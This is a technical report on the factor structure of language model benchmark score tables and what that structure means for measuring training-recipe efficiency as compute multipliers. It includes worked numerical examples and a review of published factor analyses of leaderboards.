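# The factor structure of language model benchmark scores and what it implies for measuring efficiency gains

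## Benchmark score tables, factors and compute multipliers

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring such models, such as competition mathematics problems, programming exercises or medical examination questions. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a table of scores on forty benchmarks contains far fewer than forty separate facts about each model. Researchers have used principal component analysis and factor analysis, two methods from statistics and psychology, to find out how many it contains.

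The same scores are also used to measure progress. Developers get better models partly by using more computation for training (training compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) and partly by finding better recipes, meaning architectures, data and training procedures that get more out of each operation. Analysts commonly express the gain from a better recipe as a multiplier on compute. For example, a new recipe might perform as well as its predecessor would with four times the training compute. The multiplier for the same improvement can differ greatly between benchmarks. Whether these differences are real, and how many separate multipliers are needed to describe progress, depends partly on how many dimensions the scores have.

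### One weighted sum for a small table

The table below shows invented scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The figures in brackets are approximations rebuilt from a single number per model, as explained below.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 (24) | 30 (27) | 50 (50) |
| Model 2 | 35 (33) | 25 (35) | 60 (55) |
| Model 3 | 50 (44) | 50 (45) | 55 (62) |
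| Model 4 | 60 (66) | 70 (65) | 75 (74) |
| Model 5 | 85 (83) | 75 (79) | 85 (84) |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here mathematics and coding correlate at 0.915, mathematics and knowledge at 0.918, and coding and knowledge at 0.852. Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) also found positive correlations among human mental tests and proposed that a single general intelligence underlies them. The first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

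Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The usual first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis* that without this step the result would change with the units of measurement, and a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one with a narrow spread. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone could raise the variance. The best weights form an eigenvector v of the correlation matrix R, so Rv = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the weighted sum. Each later component is the weighted sum with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, and there are as many components as benchmarks.

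For the invented table, the first component's weights are 0.586, 0.572 and 0.573, so it is nearly a plain average of the standardised scores. Its eigenvalue is 2.79, and the other two are 0.15 and 0.06. Each of the three standardised columns has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 2.79/3, or 93%, of the total variance. Multiplying a model's component score by a benchmark's weight and then undoing the standardising gives an estimate of the model's score on that benchmark. Coding scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.6, and Model 5 has a component score of 2.25, so its estimated coding score is 50 + 2.25 × 0.572 × 22.6 = 79. Its true score is 75.

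The reconstructed scores differ from the actual ones by about four points on average. The largest error is for Model 2 on coding, where the actual score is 25 and the reconstructed score is 35, because the model is worse at coding than its overall level suggests. Adding the second component, which is almost exactly coding minus knowledge, would remove most of that error. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example of the same pattern from palaeontology, using nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The weights of the first component all have the same sign, so it measures overall size, while the second contrasts lengths with heights and widths, so it measures shape. The signs themselves are arbitrary, since reversing all of them gives an equally good solution, but if every benchmark can have a positive weight at once, the first component is a general factor.

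### What benchmarks share, and what each has to itself

A component is a piece of arithmetic on the table. A factor is a hypothesis about where the table came from: an unobserved variable that produces the correlations, while each benchmark also has some variance of its own. In symbols, the standardised score on benchmark j is

z_j = λ_j1 f_1 + … + λ_jk f_k + e_j,

where the f's are the factors, the λ's are the loadings (λ now carries two subscripts and no longer means an eigenvalue), and e_j is whatever belongs to benchmark j alone. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, set out the standard assumptions: the factors have unit variance and do not correlate with one another, and the e's correlate neither with the factors nor among themselves. It follows that

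R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. Ψ is a diagonal matrix, so the correlation between two different benchmarks comes entirely from ΛΛᵀ. With one factor, that correlation is the product of the two benchmarks' loadings. Each benchmark's variance of 1 splits into its communality (the sum of its squared loadings) and its uniqueness (its diagonal entry in Ψ).

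With one factor and three benchmarks, one can solve for the loadings by hand. The squared loading of mathematics is 0.915 × 0.918 / 0.852, or about 0.99, and the other two follow in the same way.

| Benchmark | Weight in first component | Correlation with first component | Factor loading | Communality | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.586 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
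| Coding | 0.572 | 0.956 | 0.921 | 0.849 | 0.151 |
| Knowledge | 0.573 | 0.957 | 0.925 | 0.855 | 0.145 |

The product of the loadings for mathematics and coding, 0.993 × 0.921, equals their correlation of 0.915. This perfect fit is not evidence for the factor, because three loadings were fitted to only three correlations. With ten benchmarks, ten loadings would have to reproduce 45 correlations, and they may well fail to.

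Loadings and variance shares are both easy to misread, as the table shows. In principal component analysis, "loading" often means the weight in the second column, which shrinks as benchmarks are added, and sometimes the correlation in the third. Krakauer lists loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks, which correspond to correlations of about 0.95 in his data. They look weak because five equal weights whose squares sum to 1 are 0.447 each. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) also points out that component weights and factor loadings estimate different quantities. A variance share is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes a component or a factor, and whether it is a share of total or common variance. In the invented table, the single factor accounts for 90% of the total variance (the mean of the three communalities), less than the component's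 93%, but for 100% of the common variance, since there is no other factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes principal component analysis and factor analysis in the same notation and finds that the former, treated as a model of common factors, is the factor model with benchmark-specific error set to zero. It in effect assumes that no benchmark has an unusual answer format or phrasing that lowers some models' scores and not others'. Where benchmarks do have such peculiarities, they affect the component scores. Maimon and colleagues preferred factor analysis for this reason, since a single idiosyncratic benchmark with high variance can dominate a component, whereas the factor model assigns the variance peculiar to that benchmark to Ψ. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) draws the same contrast between total and shared variance.

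If a new training recipe greatly improves one benchmark and leaves the others unchanged, factor analysis would probably assign most of the improvement to unique variance. Unique variance can include real skill as well as error. In a table with one chess benchmark and forty reading tests, for example, skill at chess would be unique variance, and it could appear as a factor only if the table included a second chess benchmark. The number of factors therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the table includes.

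### Rotation and the names of factors

With more than one factor, the correlations no longer determine the loadings uniquely. Let T be any rotation matrix, so that TTᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing Λ by ΛT changes the loadings, but (ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, so the communalities and the fit to the correlations stay the same.

The same benchmark scores can be equally compatible with different descriptions of the underlying abilities. For example, a table might have equal numbers of mathematics and reading benchmarks, and two factors. Each mathematics benchmark loads 0.8 on the first factor and 0.4 on the second, while each reading benchmark loads 0.8 and −0.4. Two mathematics benchmarks then correlate at 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and a mathematics benchmark correlates with a reading benchmark at 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.85 and 0.28 for mathematics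 and 0.28 and 0.85 for reading, but the correlations are still 0.80 and 0.48. An analyst would report a general ability plus a relative strength in mathematics or reading from the original loadings, but would naturally report a mathematics skill and a reading skill from the rotated ones.

Analysts usually rotate towards "simple structure", in which each benchmark loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. The most common procedure, varimax, picks the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to behavioural measurements of models. In the example, varimax would pick the two skills, and the largest share of the common variance held by any factor would fall from 80%, for the general factor, to 50%, for each skill. *One Capability or Many?* objects to varimax because, when there is a strong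 general factor, forcing the axes to be uncorrelated spreads that factor's variance over several of them and hides its dominance. It therefore measures dominance on the unrotated solution. Other rotations let the factors correlate, which is often more plausible for skills, but then the factors' shares of variance no longer add up to a whole and can't be compared with the percentages from a component analysis.

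The name of a factor is therefore an interpretation. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose names from summaries of each factor's highest-loading tasks, and they state that the names play no part in the fitting. One surprising result is that TriviaQA, a set of question-answering problems, loads on the factor they call long-document comprehension. A researcher can instead commit to an interpretation beforehand by fixing some loadings at zero and testing whether the factor model still fits. This is called confirmatory factor analysis, while exploratory factor analysis leaves every loading free. Confirmatory tests can reject a proposed grouping of benchmarks into skills, but when a grouping passes, other groupings may fit equally well.

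### How many factors to keep

The oldest of the usual rules keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. A standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so a factor with an eigenvalue below 1 explains less variance than a single benchmark. But sampling error pushes the leading eigenvalues above 1 even in pure noise, and the effect is larger when there are fewer models. Krakauer found a second eigenvalue above 1 in a batch of four models on four benchmarks and warned that four models could not confirm a second factor. The second eigenvalue is weak evidence because a table of four models has at most three non-zero eigenvalues. These must sum to 4, the number of benchmarks, so they average at least 1.33 whatever the scores are.

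One can also keep components until together they explain a chosen share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% a common but subjective cut-off, and Maimon and colleagues combined an 85% threshold with the eigenvalue rule. Either threshold would keep one component in the invented table, but a 95% threshold would keep two, and we can't determine from the data which threshold is right.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, replaces the fixed cutoff with a comparison to random data. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real table, computes their eigenvalues, and records the mean or 95th percentile for each position (largest, second largest, and so on). The analyst then keeps factors, from the largest down, as long as the real eigenvalue exceeds the random one. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM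 Agents* uses 500 simulated tables and the 95th percentile. In *One Capability or Many?* the first eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 for random data, and the second was 0.91, compared with 1.57, so only the first factor was kept.

Parallel analysis is the best founded of the three rules, but it only tests whether a factor is larger than chance would make it. With enough rows, very small factors pass. In *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on software for analysing questionnaires, parallel analysis of some 874,000 responses to a personality questionnaire suggested ten factors, where the theory behind the questionnaire has five. The paper suggests sample size as the reason but does not test this. Leaderboards of language models can be large too. Kearns ran parallel analysis on 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and kept five factors. Tables of frontier models may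 have only a few dozen rows, so a real but modest factor can easily fall below the random threshold. Studies may therefore report different numbers of dimensions because they used different rules or sample sizes, not because the models differ.

### Multipliers on training compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combined compute growth and recipe improvements in one quantity, effective compute, which is the compute an older recipe would have needed to reach the newer capability. The paper estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Compute itself grew 300,000 times, and efficiency gains account for the remaining factor of 25.

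*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the multiplier for a single benchmark. With training compute fixed at C, an improvement raises the score above what the old method achieves. C′ is the estimated compute at which the old method would have reached that higher score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, or efficiency multiplier.

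Suppose an older recipe scores 60 on a mathematics benchmark with 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 5 points with every doubling of compute. A newer recipe scores 70 with the same compute. The older recipe would need two doublings to match it, so the newer recipe's compute multiplier is 4. On a knowledge benchmark, the older recipe has the same score and the same gain per doubling, but the newer one scores only 65, so the multiplier is 2. Dispersion is the spread of such multipliers across benchmarks, either for one improvement or for all improvements from the same period, and in this example the two multipliers are one doubling apart.

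Published gaps between benchmarks can be far wider. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training a model on human examples and preferences, had a compute multiplier of more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but brought no gain on many more. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text had a multiplier of about 5 on science benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of these figures are lower bounds taken from other people's papers, so they place little confidence in any single one. Still, the difference between a gain of thousands and no gain is hard to attribute to noise. These enhancements mostly target particular tasks, however, so a better recipe for pre-training, the long initial run on general text, would not necessarily have such uneven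 effects.

Error can fully explain smaller gaps. In the invented example, if the measured gain is 2.5 points too high on mathematics and 2.5 points too low on knowledge, both true gains are 7.5 points and both true multipliers are 2.8. The difference between the measured multipliers is then entirely error. The same error has a larger effect where scores respond weakly to compute, as they do near a benchmark's ceiling. If scores rise by 1 point per doubling of compute, an error of 2.5 points multiplies or divides the estimated multiplier by 5.7.

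A multiplier may also depend on how much compute one has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. They compared the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM network, measuring both by prediction error on text. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient error threshold and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. Two benchmarks that become informative at different scales could therefore show different multipliers for the same improvement, even if both were free of measurement error and measured the same skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which derives a yearly efficiency gain from a single capability scale, acknowledges that the rate at 10²⁵ FLOP might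 differ from the rate at 10²¹. A single scale gives only one multiplier at any given level of compute, so it cannot show how multipliers vary across benchmarks.

Multipliers may differ between benchmarks at the same compute because of measurement error, or because there are several kinds of progress moving at different speeds. If every benchmark depended on one factor alone, an improvement that raised the factor would be worth the same amount of compute on all of them, and the multipliers would differ only because of error. For a difference to last, the scores must also depend on something else, either shared between benchmarks or specific to one, that better recipes and additional compute change in different proportions.

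## How many multipliers a factor structure requires

Benchmarks can depend on several skills and still give the same multiplier. What matters is whether a better recipe improves the skills in the same proportions as extra compute does. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, supply equations from which one can work this out. They wanted to predict how large models would perform without training any, so they pooled about 100 public models and assumed that all scores depend on a few shared skills. In their model, families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into skill. Slightly simplified, the equations are

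y_j = λ_j·S + a_j

S = θ log₁₀ C + ν.

Here y_j is a model's transformed score on benchmark j, S is the list of its K skill levels, λ_j is the list of the benchmark's loadings on those skills, and a_j is a constant. The dot product λ_j·S is λ_j1 S_1 + … + λ_jK S_K. The usual transformation is the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. It has no floor or ceiling, so it can follow a straight line. In the second equation, θ_k is the amount of skill k that a model gains from ten times the training compute, and ν_k is the recipe's offset, which raises or lowers skill k by the same amount at every level of compute.

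Ruan and colleagues let both θ and ν vary between families. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) keep the slopes common to all families and let only the offset for each skill vary. They interpret this offset as the family's efficiency at that skill. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise combines family-specific abilities with separate loadings for each benchmark. With common slopes, a better recipe only changes ν, by some amount Δν.

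Ruan and colleagues also convert a model's skill back into compute by calculating how many FLOP a reference family, Meta's Llama 2, would have needed to match it on a given task. They label the axes of their graphs with the result. The same conversion gives an efficiency multiplier if the reference family was trained with the older recipe. The derivation that follows, including its special cases and worked examples, is original to this report.

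Suppose a developer trains a model with the new recipe and compute C. Its transformed score is (λ_j·θ) log₁₀ C + λ_j·(ν + Δν) + a_j. With the old recipe and compute C′, the score would be (λ_j·θ) log₁₀ C′ + λ_j·ν + a_j. If the two scores are equal, a_j and λ_j·ν drop out, which leaves

(λ_j·θ)(log₁₀ C′ − log₁₀ C) = λ_j·Δν.

The multiplier on benchmark j is M_j = C′/C, so

log₁₀ M_j = (λ_j·Δν) / (λ_j·θ).

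The numerator is what the new recipe adds to the transformed score, and the denominator is what ten times the compute would add.

### One skill

With a single skill, λ_j is one number that appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and log₁₀ M_j = Δν/θ for every benchmark. A benchmark with a high loading responds more to both the new recipe and compute, by the same factor. If measured multipliers differ between benchmarks, either the measurements contain error or the one-skill model is wrong.

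*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this case. Its capability score is k log F + b, where F is training FLOP and the logarithm is natural, so a rise of Δb gives a multiplier of exp(Δb/k). Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, but neither appears in the formula for the multiplier. The paper assumes a single capability number for simplicity and acknowledges that the assumption is false. Its estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across three generations of Llama models, which moved the central estimate of the yearly gain from about 20 to about 4. This uncertainty can't produce dispersion, because an error in k changes the logarithm of every benchmark's multiplier in the same proportion. Estimating the slope separately for each benchmark can produce dispersion, because the errors then differ.

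The one-skill model can fail when a recipe improves something specific to one benchmark, such as handling of its answer format. If the improvement adds Δe_j to the transformed score, the logarithm of the multiplier rises by Δe_j/(λ_jθ) on that benchmark alone.

It can also fail to give a constant multiplier because the new recipe has a different slope, θ′. The formula then becomes

log₁₀ M = [Δν + (θ′ − θ) log₁₀ C] / θ.

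The loading still cancels, but the multiplier now depends on compute. Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found that prediction error scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. Comparing the benchmarks at the same compute removes any dispersion that arises in this way.

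Offsets also add up in this model, so the multipliers of successive improvements should multiply. But when Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes between their LSTM and their modern transformer, they got a total of 21.7, while the measured total was 7.9. One can still apply the formula to the total change between two recipes, but one can't calculate that total by multiplying gains from separate experiments.

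### Several skills

With K skills, nothing cancels automatically. One can rewrite the formula as

log₁₀ M_j = Σ_k w_jk (Δν_k/θ_k), where w_jk = λ_jk θ_k / (λ_j·θ).

Each Δν_k/θ_k is the logarithm of a multiplier for one skill alone, and the weights w_jk sum to 1. A skill has a large weight if the benchmark depends on it heavily and compute improves it quickly. When all the weights are positive, the benchmark's multiplier is a weighted geometric average of the skill multipliers, since the formula averages logarithms, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

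For example, suppose ten times the compute adds 1 unit to both mathematics and knowledge, while a new recipe adds 0.6 to mathematics and 0.2 to knowledge. The skill multipliers are 10^0.6 = 4.0 for mathematics and 10^0.2 = 1.6 for knowledge. A physics benchmark that loads equally on both has a multiplier of 10^0.4 = 2.5.

The skill multipliers, however, depend on the choice of axes, which the analyst is free to rotate. In the example, an analyst could replace mathematics and knowledge with their sum and their difference. Compute then adds 2 units to the sum and nothing to the difference, while the recipe adds 0.8 to the sum and 0.4 to the difference. The multiplier for the sum is 10^0.4 = 2.5, and the difference has no finite multiplier. On the original axes, the same recipe had multipliers of 4.0 and 1.6. The benchmark multipliers stay the same because the loadings change along with the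 skills, leaving λ_j·Δν and λ_j·θ unchanged. Benchmark multipliers are therefore safer to compare between studies than skill multipliers.

### When one multiplier is enough

Suppose Δν = cθ for some number c, so that the recipe changes the skills in the same proportions as compute does. Then λ_j·Δν = c(λ_j·θ), so log₁₀ M_j = c on every benchmark, regardless of the number of skills or the loadings, and the improvement is indistinguishable from extra compute.

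The converse also holds if the benchmarks are varied enough. If every benchmark gives log₁₀ M_j = c, then λ_j·(Δν − cθ) = 0 for all of them, which requires Δν = cθ when the loadings span all K dimensions. But if the benchmarks all load on the skills in the same ratio, such as ten similar mathematics tests, they will agree for any improvement, so their agreement doesn't show whether the improvement is parallel to θ.

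Whether real improvements are close to parallel depends on what kind they are. Enhancements for particular tasks, such as learning to use a calculator, change only a few entries of Δν. Extra compute tends to help more generally, as Davidson and colleagues observe, so θ has many sizeable entries, and task-specific enhancements should therefore produce dispersion. Better pre-training could more plausibly produce a parallel change, but the equations don't guarantee it. For instance, a dataset with more program code could improve coding, relative to everything else, more than a tenfold increase in compute would.

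### Skills that compute barely improves

A multiplier becomes very large when its denominator, θ_k, is close to zero. If ten times the compute adds only 0.01 to a skill and a new recipe adds 0.2, the skill's multiplier is 10^20. The recipe's improvement may be modest, but no realistic amount of compute would match it. The multiplier is unbounded at θ_k = 0.

Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that a high compute-equivalent gain may mean only that extra compute doesn't help. Instruction following is a likely example. In Maia Polo and colleagues' fitted model, further training on instructions changed this skill far more than model size or the amount of training text did, which would help explain the multiplier above 3,900 for InstructGPT. On a mathematics benchmark, Davidson and colleagues calculated a multiplier of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with a majority vote over many answers.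 They obtained it by extending a straight line far beyond the data, and they consider some figures produced this way implausibly high.

The slope also depends on how a developer would spend the extra compute. Sloth treats the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) as separate inputs, and finds that reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters. If the older model's developer spent the extra compute only on tokens, reasoning would improve slowly, and a new recipe's multiplier for reasoning would look large. Published multipliers are easier to compare when their calculation assumes the best split of the older recipe's compute between parameters and tokens.

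In some cases no multiplier exists. Gundlach and colleagues note that an older algorithm may stop improving before it reaches the newer one's performance. Davidson and colleagues exclude tasks that a bare language model can't do at all, such as running chemistry experiments with laboratory equipment. Very large and undefined multipliers show that the recipe changed something that compute doesn't, but the difference between 10^6 and 10^20 has little practical meaning. For skills with such multipliers, the gain in score is more informative.

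### Unequal multipliers with a 97% component

One multiplier can be far from enough even when the first component accounts for nearly all the variance in a score table. An example with two skills and two benchmarks shows why.

Let θ = (1, 0.1), so compute improves the first skill ten times as fast as the second. Across the models in the table, log₁₀ C has a standard deviation of 1. The recipes' offsets have standard deviations of 0.5 on the first skill and 0.2 on the second, and are independent of each other and of compute. Benchmark A is S_1 + S_2 and benchmark B is S_1 − S_2. B's negative loading on the second skill is plausible because second factors often contrast one group of benchmarks with another.

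The variances follow from these assumptions:

- S_1 has variance 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.
- S_2 has variance 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.
- Their covariance is 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, because both depend on compute.
- A has variance 1.25 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 1.50.
- B has variance 1.25 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 1.10.
- The covariance of A and B is 1.25 − 0.05 = 1.20.

The correlation between A and B is therefore 1.20/√(1.50 × 1.10) = 0.934. With the two benchmarks standardised, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 0.934)/2, or 96.7%. Without standardising, it is 96.8%.

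Now let a new recipe add 0.5 to the first skill and 0.2 to the second.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the new recipe | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Gain from ten times the compute | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| log₁₀ M | 0.7/1.1 = 0.636 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.333 |
| Multiplier | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The new recipe is worth twice as much compute on A as on B. It is not an unusual recipe, as it is one standard deviation above average on each skill. If one picks two recipes at random from this population, the difference between log₁₀ M on A and on B has a standard deviation of 0.59, which corresponds to a ratio of nearly 4 between the multipliers. (The multiplier on B is also lower than both skill multipliers, which are 10^0.5 = 3.2 and 10² = 100. This can happen because B has a negative weight on the second skill.)

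The first component is so large because the models differ so much in compute. One standard deviation of compute is a factor of ten, and it moves both benchmarks in the same direction. The next table uses the same recipes and benchmarks but changes the spread of compute.

| Standard deviation of log₁₀ C | Correlation of A and B | Share of first component | Multipliers on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
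| 0 | 0.724 | 86% | 4.3 and 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.847 | 92% | 4.3 and 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.934 | 97% | 4.3 and 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 99% | 4.3 and 2.2 |

An analyst could thus raise the share from 86% to 99% by adding very small and very large models to the table, without making the recipes any more alike. Kearns argues that scale dominates real leaderboards in this way, making the first factor or component largely a proxy for model size. The variance share reflects all the differences among the models in a table, most of which may be differences in compute, whereas dispersion depends only on the differences between recipes and their direction relative to θ.

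Variance is measured in squared distances, so the second component's share of it also understates that component's importance. In the unstandardised example, the second component accounts for about 3% of the variance, but its standard deviation is 18% of the first component's. Moving one standard deviation along it raises A as much as multiplying compute by 1.5 would, and lowers B as much as dividing compute by 1.8 would.

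A low variance share for the first component also does not imply that progress needs several multipliers, because developers may specialise in different directions while the average recipe improves parallel to θ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found, for example, that some of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one with images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Such differences between models of the same period lower the first component's share. They produce dispersion in a comparison of a Claude recipe with a Gemini recipe, but not necessarily in a comparison of this year's average recipe with last year's.

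### Rescaling a benchmark

Calculating a multiplier requires only that two scores be equal, and equal scores stay equal under any strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm. The multiplier is therefore the same whether a benchmark reports percentages or logits. The straight-line equations above require a suitable transformation of the scores, but the multiplier they describe does not depend on it.

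Variance shares lack this property because they depend on correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits. If compute and the offsets follow normal distributions, replacing B with e^B in the example and leaving A alone lowers the correlation from 0.934 to 0.692 and the first component's share from 97% to 85%. Every model keeps its rank on both benchmarks, and the new recipe's multipliers are still 4.3 and 2.2.

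This invariance requires data from the old recipe at the matching score. Suppose the old recipe scores 40%, 50% and 60% with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. If a new recipe scores 60% with 10²³ FLOP, its multiplier is 10 on any scale. If it scores 80% with the same compute, the analyst has to extrapolate the old recipe's scores. Extending the straight line in percentages gives a multiplier of 1,000, while extending it in logits gives about 2,600. The analyst can create a difference between two benchmarks by choosing a scale for the extrapolation. Averaging several benchmarks before matching scores causes a similar problem, because the average depends on how each benchmark is scaled.

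### What the data would have to show

To count multipliers, one would ideally have a table with a row for each improvement, a column for each benchmark, and log₁₀ M in each cell. The table below adds a third benchmark, D = 2S_1 + S_2, to the example. The multipliers are in brackets.

| Change in the two skills | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.05) | 0.50 (3.2) | 0.50 (3.2) | 0.50 (3.2) |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.64 (4.3) | 0.33 (2.2) | 0.57 (3.7) |
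| (1.0, 0.4) | 1.27 (18.7) | 0.67 (4.6) | 1.14 (13.9) |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.09 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.2) | 0.14 (1.4) |

One multiplier is enough if the entries in every row are equal apart from error, as they are in the first. This has to hold across many improvements, and across benchmarks that load on the skills in different ratios. Judging the error requires repeated measurements, and benchmarks with shallow slopes need a wider margin for error. An error in the estimate of the new model's own compute matters less here because it shifts the whole row by the same amount, which makes the overall gain wrong but leaves the dispersion unchanged.

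Each entry in the third row is twice the corresponding entry in the second, so the two rows differ only in size. If all improvements were like these, benchmarks would have different multipliers, but a single rate of progress would still describe them, because the gain on one benchmark could be converted to the gain on each of the others at a fixed rate.

The whole table needs two multipliers because the ratio between A and B changes from row to row. D can be predicted from A and B, since its log₁₀ M is 0.79 times A's plus 0.21 times B's in every row. An analyst could test whether two multipliers are enough by estimating such weights from some improvements and checking whether they hold for the others. If a benchmark persistently departs from the prediction and similar benchmarks do not, the cause is probably specific to that benchmark rather than a further skill.

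K skills allow at most K independent patterns in the table, and fewer if developers improve the skills in only a few combinations. Finding K patterns requires at least K improvements and K benchmarks, and checking that there are no more requires at least one extra of each. A single comparison between an old and a new recipe can show that their multipliers differ across benchmarks, but not how many separate rates of progress there are.

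## Factor analyses of public leaderboards

Tables of benchmark scores are much easier to assemble than tables of efficiency multipliers, because leaderboards are public, while calculating a multiplier requires training details that developers often keep private. Since 2023, several groups have run factor or component analyses on tables of scores, and they report between one and eight dimensions. They seem to disagree mostly because they chose different models, benchmarks and statistical rules.

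### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed scores from HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. The data covered 27 tasks and 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which balances a factor model's fit against its simplicity, indicated three factors, as did a Bayesian analysis that estimates the number of factors as part of the fit. After a rotation that lets factors correlate, Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, core language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, which add up to 82% before rounding.

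The three-factor model reproduces the correlations poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small sample. Two of the factors also depend on very few models. The published factor scores imply that two models, the largest versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, account for 78% of the variance in reasoning. Another 23 models score between 0 and 0.6 standard deviations below the average on that factor. The smallest InstructGPT model alone accounts for 56% of the variance in language modelling.

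TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, have the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that models do better on both by working out an answer than by recalling one. One could equally describe the factor as the abilities that only the two large InstructGPT models had.

They then compared the factors with model size and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). The logarithm of the number of parameters correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling, and they concluded that size matters most for comprehension. With only 29 models, these differences may well be due to chance. Williams's test, which compares two correlations measured on the same sample, gives a p-value of about 0.2 for comprehension against either of the other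 factors. The difference is clearer for instruction tuning, which correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling, with 95% confidence intervals that are far apart.

Later in 2023, Ilić analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of openly available models. He found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in their benchmark scores and had a correlation of 0.49 with model size.

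Many entries on that leaderboard are slight variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac therefore cut a newer download of 3,862 models to 591 reasonably distinct ones for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. All the correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests.

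Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors below the general one, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that model gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index (another measure of fit, with the same 0.95 threshold) of 0.81. Two factors raised it only to 0.87. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a second factor independent of it. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, and the second covered six tests of knowledge and reading. This model fitted acceptably once they allowed extra correlation within three pairs of similar tests. Because they found the model by exploring the same data, its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

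Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor is intelligence. They associate intelligence with solving novel problems, but a model may have learned much of what these tests cover during training. If so, "achievement" would be the better word. A training recipe that adds material resembling the tests raises achievement, but the efficiency multiplier measured on those tests may not carry over to new problems.

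Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. They analysed the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They labelled the three components general capability, reasoning (with large weights on mathematics and code) and programming. In a separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, three components accounted for 98.6% of the variance.

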